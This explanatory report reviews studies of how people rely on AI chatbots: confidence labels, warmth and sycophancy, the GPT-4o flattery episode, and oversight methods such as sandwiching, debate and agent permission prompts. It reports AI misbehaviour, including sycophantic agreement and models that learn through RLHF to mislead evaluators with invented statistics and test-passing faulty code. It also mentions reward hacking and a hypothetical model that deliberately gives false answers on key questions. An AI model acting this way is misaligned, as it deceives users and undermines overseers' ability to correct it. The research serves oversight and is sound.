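A chatbot could show its confidence in a separate label instead of through its wording. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such labels are right and when they are wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, compared with about 26 percent for people in a pilot study.

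The confidence label was "calibrated" on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" on seven, where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence. Advice with calibrated labels raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and advice with miscalibrated labels raised it by only 2.

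When the AI was right but not confident, people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it. The study's index of this tendency is 1 when people reject correct advice as often as they accept it, and higher when they reject it more often. It was 6.29 when the AI's confidence was low and 0.54 when it was high. A matching index for people who abandon a right answer to follow wrong advice was 0.14 when confidence was low and 0.46 when it was high. Understated confidence therefore did a good deal of harm, though most discussion is about overconfident AI.

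Everyone in the experiment saw both calibrated and miscalibrated labels from the same AI and had no way to tell them apart, so the experiment doesn't quite compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label pointed the right way eight times and the wrong way seven times. The simplest reading of the results is that people followed the label, which helped them when it was right. Everyone also saw the puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty could have affected the comparison.

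Participants found the advice slightly more useful when its label was calibrated (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). Stated confidence made a larger difference (2.48 for high confidence compared with 1.87 for low). Developers who train or choose systems by users' ratings will therefore reward confidence much more than calibration.

### Less over-reliance or less reliance?

In their experiment with law school questions and jars of beans, Bo and colleagues also tested three interventions meant to make reliance more appropriate. One was a disclaimer that encouraged people to verify the advice. Another highlighted the words the model was least certain of. The third rewrote the advice to guide people towards the answer without stating it.

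The interventions reduced over-reliance, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law school questions. Leaving out the direct answer helped people stick to their own correct judgements, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse opinion of the advice.

These interventions would have looked successful if only over-reliance had been reported. For example, a warning might lower a user's acceptance of correct answers from 90 to 70 percent and of wrong answers from 60 to 40 percent. Her over-reliance falls by a third, but her discrimination, the gap between the two rates, stays at 30 points. If the chatbot is right 85 percent of the time, then out of every 100 answers she accepts 3 fewer wrong ones and rejects 17 more correct ones. That could be worthwhile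 for questions about drug interactions but not for recipes.

Highlighting uncertainty can even increase reliance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. A different display, which marked uncertainty about "relations" (the study's term), led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They may have assumed the display meant the answer had already been checked. The hedges in the medical experiment had the opposite effect, so developers can't assume that showing doubt will send people to other sources.

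The evidence on hedges is also mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier findings that hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but did not make them more accurate.

### Could a calibration score predict reliance?

Among the scores measured without users, model calibration is perhaps the most likely to predict appropriate reliance. Unlike a truthfulness score, a model's confidence can vary from one answer to the next, so the woman with the tablets could use it to decide whether to check the answer about ibuprofen. To do that, she has to see the model's confidence and understand it, and the confidence has to generally be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong.

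A calibration score based on a model's internal probabilities describes something different from the phrases that users read, as the Llama models' uninformative wording suggests. Since users never see those probabilities, there is little reason to expect the score to predict how well they tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that this discrimination was about 0.6 for all three models they tested. PaLM 2's internal confidence was slightly less informative than that of the other two models, but its readers discriminated slightly better. Three models tested on two kinds of question can't establish whether there is a relationship. To be relevant to users, a score would have to measure the confidence that the chatbot expresses.

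People also vary widely in what they take "very confident" to mean, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Numbers don't entirely solve this. Fregosi and colleagues point out that some studies have treated 75 percent as high confidence and others as medium. They also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions, because people misread probabilities. If people underreact to a stated 80 percent, a higher figure may help them more than the accurate one. But an exaggeration that helps on average could do serious harm when a confident medical answer is wrong.

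The third condition is easy to overlook because a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose chatbots C and D each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. C states 80 percent confidence every time. D states 98 percent confidence on 50 questions and gets 49 right, and states 62 percent on the other 50 and gets 31 right. Both have a calibration error of zero. A user who checks every answer given with less than 90 percent confidence would check all 100 of C's answers and catch all 20 errors. With D, she would check only 50 answers and catch 19 of the 20 errors.

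If ties count as half, chatbot C has a discrimination score of 0.5 and chatbot D has a score of 0.78, about the same as GPT-4o's internal confidence in the trivia experiment. A developer who wants to help users decide which answers to check should therefore publish this score alongside the calibration error. The experiment by Fregosi and colleagues also supports this, because their "calibrated" labels helped by guiding people correctly on individual puzzles.

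Clear, informative confidence may not improve decisions if users have no better way to decide when the AI is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes another experiment in which people accepted more of an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty. The medical participants could search the internet, and those who saw first-person hedges got more answers right. A good calibration score would probably mean more for someone who can call a pharmacist than for someone with nobody to ask.

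## Does a chatbot's persona change trust regardless of accuracy?

A chatbot may hedge one answer and not the next, but its persona usually stays the same, so users can't tell from a friendly manner which answers to doubt. A friendly manner can still affect reliance by changing how often the model is wrong and how much people trust it.

A persona's effects on accuracy and on trust can add up. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its users accept 70 percent of its answers, whether right or wrong, so they accept 14 errors. After its developer gives it a warmer persona, it gets 27 wrong and users accept 80 percent, so they accept about 22 errors. Roughly five of the eight extra errors come from lower accuracy and three from added trust. A test of the model alone could detect only the loss of accuracy.

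### What warmth does to the model

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied how making a chatbot warmer affects its accuracy. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with more empathy and validation but the same facts. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

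The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions (MedQA), 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. Most models now reject GPT-3's claim that coughing can help during a heart attack, but one warm model replied, "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

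Warmth did more damage when the user's message was sad or contained a mistake, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

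The paper's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rise was 7.4 points for plain questions and exceeded 10 only when users were sad or mistaken. Even 7.4 points is a large increase for models that were mostly right to begin with. On average, errors rose by about 60 percent relative to the original error rates.

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on responses rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. Companies that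 build products on somebody else's model often change its persona this way.

Some common tests didn't detect the problem. Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on MMLU and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who published only those scores could make a chatbot less truthful without any visible change in its results. TruthfulQA detected the loss, but its questions contain no sadness or mistaken beliefs, so it would understate the loss for the users whom warmth affects most. Ibrahim and colleagues don't know why some tests were affected and others weren't.

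When asked, people agreed that the retrained models seemed warmer, but the study did not measure whether they trusted those models more or accepted more of their wrong answers.

### What agreement does to trust

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models sided with users who described something they had done or planned to do. On requests for everyday advice, the models endorsed the user's actions far more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of the selected posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average.

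Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such responses affect users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the effect of sycophantic responses relative to critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

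| Outcome | Experiment 1 (804 people) | Experiment 2 (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

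The effects on trust were modest, around half a point, but in the wrong direction. In the first two experiments, people trusted an adviser that contradicted the forum's consensus more than they trusted one that agreed with it.

The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect of its own on trust, willingness to return or how right people felt they were. Sycophancy increased trust in the adviser's integrity less when the style was warm. People therefore seem to have responded mostly to whether the adviser took their side, so removing a chatbot's emojis would probably change little if it still agreed with users.

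In the second experiment, some participants read that a person had written the reply, and others read that an AI had. The first group trusted the author more, but the reply changed both groups' views of the dispute equally.

Sycophancy can be hard to recognise. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Stanford University's account of the research (2026) suggests that users miss it because the models rarely say outright that the user is right. When one user asked about having pretended for two years to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, the model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. More obvious flattery may work less well. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates several aspects of sycophancy and finds that people think well of a chatbot that seems excited about what they write,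 but not of one that seems obsequious.

The experiments had no neutral adviser because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap in trust could therefore mean that agreement raises trust, that criticism lowers it, or both. The main outcomes were ratings and intentions, but participants' letters to the other person in the dispute offer some evidence about behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of letters written after a critical reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 percent of those written after a sycophantic one.

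### How agreeable should a chatbot be?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the study's human comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Strangers on a forum have no reason to be kind, while a friend who heard the same story might well take your side. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's point that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and less usable, so fewer people would adopt it.

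Cheng and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026). They agreed that no single human baseline is right, since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. Paid online judges gave results similar to the forum's. They wrote that it is an open question whether close friends would too.

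Meng's objection weakens the claim that models are more sycophantic than people, but it weakens the results on trust less. Those results came from randomly assigning participants to one of two advisers, and that comparison doesn't depend on how much human friends flatter.

### Conversational tone and false information

Health questions often have a provably correct answer, unlike most disputes between people. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) had 477 people try what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

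People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar suggest that people normally hold a low opinion of machines as mechanical and incapable of judgement, and that a conversational style keeps this opinion from coming to mind. The style may also remove a useful reason for doubt.

The experiment also tested ways to prompt checking. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two groups had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, which one group had to click and the other could ignore. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), trust fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked it. Like the banner warning of sycophancy,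 the icon gave only a general reason for doubt, whereas the button gave information about the specific answer.

The assistant was always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style harms discrimination or simply makes people believe everything more.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT in 2025 show how persona can affect people's preferences outside an experiment. On April 24 and 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It withdrew the update within days, describing it as "overly flattering or agreeable" (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 2025).

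OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its responses with *reward signals* and making high-scoring responses more common. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, though flattery can raise approval. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly "off", but no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

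In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45 percent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. GPT-5 still often validated users in tests with open-ended questions about their personal lives, but it was more trustworthy than GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measures.

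Many users nevertheless demanded GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, later explaining that some of them "preferred GPT‑4o's conversational style and warmth" and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. In response, it made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and gave users more control over the models' tone. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who said that other models can write "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

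These users had tried both models and didn't prefer the new one, despite its better scores. So for at least some people, persona can matter more than accuracy when choosing a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Release Notes* for a later model that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks".

It is harder to say how many people felt this way. Shortly before the final removal, only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Fortune estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. But OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, so the percentage excludes any free users who would have chosen it. OpenAI had also withdrawn the April update months earlier, so that was not the version people missed, though GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people even without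 it.

The episode can't show whether people relied on GPT-4o more or less appropriately, because nobody compared how often the same users accepted each model's correct and wrong answers. Someone who loved GPT-4o may have used it for company or story ideas and looked up medical questions elsewhere. Attachment might make people less willing to doubt a chatbot, but it might also lead them to use it enough to learn where it tends to fail.

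### Does accuracy still matter?

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Liao and Sundar show that a chatbot can gain trust without deserving it. They don't show that people ignore accuracy. Showing that would require a study that varies both persona and quality.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, came close to testing whether persona affects trust regardless of accuracy. They instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, and had 58 people talk to all nine combinations. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth raised trust by about the same amount whether the chatbot was competent or incompetent.

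Competence mattered much more than warmth, but nearly all of its effect came from the step from minimal to medium, which added 2.0 points. The step from medium to maximal added only 0.3. People responded much less to the difference between a decent chatbot and an excellent one, which is the difference that matters when choosing between leading models. "Competence" here meant seeming capable and coherent. The researchers didn't vary how often the answers were true, and a fluent wrong answer can seem very competent.

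Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied whether a chatbot's answers were true. They asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each person saw three correct and three wrong answers, and could search the web or consult another AI. Half of the participants saw neutrally worded answers, while the other half saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

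Participants' odds of accepting an answer were about three times as high when it was correct as when it was wrong, after adjusting for other factors such as their general trust in chatbots. So accuracy affected reliance, probably in part because people could check the answers. But they were no more likely to visit an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who already trusted chatbots checked less.

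In a study by Yazan and colleagues, warmth seems to have made people accept more of a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. It roughly doubled the odds of acceptance in both cases, and the two effects were almost the same size. The researchers conclude that warmth increases over-reliance because its effect was significant for wrong answers (p = 0.030) but not for correct ones (p = 0.057), though both results were close to the usual threshold for significance.

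Doubling the odds that someone accepts an answer could even be useful if the chatbot is usually right. Someone who would have accepted half of its answers would accept two-thirds. If 90 of every 100 answers are right, she would accept about 15 more correct answers and 2 more wrong ones. That could still do more harm than good for questions about medicines, and the calculation assumes that the warm chatbot is as accurate as the neutral one. That was true in this experiment, where the researchers fixed the answers in advance, but it may not be true in a real product, as the results from the retrained models show.

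Warmth doesn't always make a chatbot more convincing. In a second experiment, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people decide whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. A chatbot then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. Warmth on its own made the chatbot less persuasive, as did explaining the arguments in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, but neither detectably changed decisions. In every group, including the one with a plain chatbot, most of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The decision had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether they were right to change their minds.

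Naveed and Fain (2026) make the most direct comparison between test scores and users' opinions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no special instructions. They ran all four on benchmarks, including a version of TruthfulQA in which a simulated user keeps arguing for a wrong answer.

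| Persona | Accuracy on general knowledge questions | Accuracy on TruthfulQA after pushback | Responses that accepted the user's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 20% |
| No instructions | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 59% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 72% |

The general knowledge scores were almost identical, so they did not predict that one persona would keep most of its correct answers while another would abandon nearly all of its own.

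Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. The objective persona received an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the model without instructions. People also found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the model without instructions. This helps with the question Cheng and colleagues' experiments left open, because it suggests that disagreement lowers trust in a chatbot, while extra flattery raises it little. But the model without instructions was already quite sycophantic, so this study had no truly neutral version either.

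In a separate task, 198 people used the personas for feedback on emails. Another model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ detectably between personas. The less popular objective persona did not measurably harm people's work, though the emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Participants never saw the TruthfulQA answers, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so Naveed and Fain can't say whether people would still trust the objective persona less after seeing it answer correctly. Their instructions to the chatbot also changed both how much it agreed and how it expressed disagreement. If people disliked only how it disagreed, a developer could keep the objective persona's accuracy and teach it to disagree more kindly. If they disliked being contradicted at all, any increase in resistance to pushback would probably reduce trust somewhat.

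## What does this mean for oversight by non-experts?

A user's preference for an agreeable chatbot mostly affects her own decisions. An overseer's judgement of an AI system has wider effects, because other people use the system or it acts on its own. Overseers who aren't experts have to approve, rate or correct output they couldn't have produced themselves.

A *rater* marks a model's answers, and the developer uses those marks to train the model. A *user* approves a piece of work, or an AI agent's next action, before it takes effect. An *official* checks a system on behalf of an employer, a regulator or the public. All three face the same difficulty as the woman with the blood-pressure tablets, but their mistakes have different consequences. A user who approves a bad command may lose some files. If raters keep making the same mistake, the model may learn to repeat it to everyone who uses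 it.

### Training a model to win approval

People can't rate every answer a model gives during training, so they rate a sample. A second model learns to predict their ratings and supplies the reward signal. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and raters approve 80 percent of its correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60 percent. Training could raise that to 70 percent by making the model right 75 percent of the time. But approval would also reach 70 percent if its accuracy stayed at 50 percent and its wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve 60 percent of them. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which has happened.

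In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Participants judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which.

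| Task and source of the training signal | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the output was correct. The over-reliance rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, rose by about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

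Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some started out defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs now passed more often. One program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its mistake was easier to find.

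The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't simply trying less hard. When the researchers trained a model on correctness instead, it got more answers right and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from the flawed training signal rather than the training method.

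The programming result is less direct evidence about human approval, because the training signal didn't come from people. The researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, since students in a pilot study had relied on similar ones. This signal matched evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63), but it was a simulation. The models were also small, and the evaluators had little time. A stronger model may produce correct answers more easily, so the 24- and 18-point figures aren't estimates for current chatbots.

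Some later work supports the concern, and some suggests it depends on how developers collect feedback. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2026 experiments that trained models through *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker model as the judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores without doing what its developers intended, than standard training on feedback from an AI. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which learned partly from users' thumbs-up ratings, is an example of the concern in a real product, though the problem there was flattery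 more than false answers.

More raters can help if their mistakes are independent. If each rater has a 60 percent chance of judging an answer correctly, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98 percent of the time. But training for approval favours errors that many raters share. If a clever argument misleads them all in the same way, so that each has only a 40 percent chance of judging correctly, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time.

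### Getting good answers from an unreliable assistant

Overseers can also question a model before they judge its answer. To test whether this helps, researchers need questions that experts can answer reliably but participants can't. *Sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021, uses tasks on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model, and researchers use the experts' answers only to mark those results.

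Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using MMLU exam questions and questions about a short story that participants could consult for only five minutes.

| | Exam questions | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
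| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants questioned the model in several ways. Some asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them too early. Others asked about each option as a true-or-false question in a new conversation, to see whether the answers contradicted each other. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text.

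These results come from only four people per task. The researchers left out the best performer in each group of five, who had beaten the model without help, because the experiment was meant for people who needed the model. They also showed participants the right answer after every question. Real overseers often lack this feedback, though participants' accuracy improved by less than one point on average from the first half to the second. Even when the four participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19 percent of the time on exam questions and 12 percent on the stories.

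In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for the success on exam questions. People were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. But if the explanation is right, the gain will shrink as models come to know nearly everything their overseers know.

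### Checking an answer you already believe

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what you already believe. An overseer who knows that a model is usually right may start by believing its answer and then give more weight to evidence that supports it.

Recchia and colleagues tested this on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, discussed them with a model and answered again. The model was right on three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55 percent to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting every answer the model gave.

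Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, however, these participants were more accurate when the model was wrong. They were also less inclined to move towards the model's answer in general. When the model is usually right, doubting it more can add about as many errors as it prevents.

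The second experiment gave people much more time and let them use outside information. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time, while participants were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it.

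Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The same happened in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. In one Lojban question, for instance, someone could confirm that GPT-4 had translated "at the funeral" correctly and still not know whether it had chosen the right word for "cry".

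Participants' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so their research wasn't entirely one-sided. Online evidence on some of the questions may also have been misleading, which would push even an unbiased researcher towards the wrong answer. To measure the effect of seeing GPT-4's answer first, the experiment would have needed a large group who did their research before seeing it.

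Ten people did the research without any AI. They were right 73 percent of the time, about the same as the others, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their result suggests that an overseer's own research can be more useful if she does it before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose a reviewer answers two-choice questions and is right 73 percent of the time, independently of a model that is right 75 percent of the time. They would agree on about 62 questions in 100, and about 89 percent of those shared answers would be right. An expert could then look at the other 38. In practice, the reviewer and the model would probably find some of the same questions difficult, so their shared answers would be less reliable.

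### Judging a debate between models

Debate gives the judge a reason to doubt each side. Its supporters hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still tell which side has the better argument. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, selecting participants so that about half started with a false belief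 about the topic.

| Study and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate protects against the overreliance that Rahman and colleagues found with a single adviser. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the adviser's answer 74.7 percent of the time when it correctly contradicted them. People whose first answer was right gave it up 50.7 percent of the time when the adviser wrongly contradicted them. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to benefit from an adviser that was wrong half the time.

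People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9 percent of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. Debate's advantage in final accuracy was smaller for sceptical people (4.7 points) and could have been due to chance.

The gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks. Participants started below 50 percent accuracy because the researchers recruited many people with false beliefs, so even random answers after the debate would have raised accuracy by almost 9 points. Participants' final accuracy was 57.6 percent, 9 points higher than that of people with a single adviser. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, and a 9-point difference between groups that small could easily be due to chance.

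Across these and earlier experiments, a few conditions seem to make debate more useful:

- **The debaters know something the judge doesn't.** In earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without such an advantage, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources.
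- **The judge isn't already sure.** Among Rahman and colleagues' participants with low initial confidence, 76.7 percent of final answers were right after a debate and 56.4 percent after a single adviser. Carro and colleagues found a similar but much smaller tendency, which was not statistically significant.
- **Several people judge independently.** A vote that gave more weight to confident judges produced the highest accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment. When groups of people discussed the debate afterwards, their accuracy didn't improve further.

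Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could have been due to chance. These models could often answer correctly on their own, so they had less to gain than people did.

The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it might be in practice, because real models usually argue for their own best answer. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with only a modern leading model's own answer and argument. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, someone who judges its debates with 70 percent accuracy would be right more often by accepting its answers.

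The case for debate is therefore strongest when people can't assume that a model is trying to give correct answers. A model that deliberately gives false answers on important questions could have an excellent record on everything else. Accepting all its recommendations would be the worst policy on those important questions, where oversight matters most. The experiments give some evidence that an opponent helps in this situation, but the judges were still wrong in 30 to 42 percent of cases.

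### Approving an agent's actions

Users of AI agents often have much less time than debate judges. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer and traditionally asked for permission first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

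A 97 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show over-reliance, because most commands are probably safe. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a user who approves 97 percent of all commands could be too cautious. The high rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that people check them carefully either, since they may reject a plan just because they want something different.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment that measured errors directly. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission request, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits the finding from studies of older machines that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

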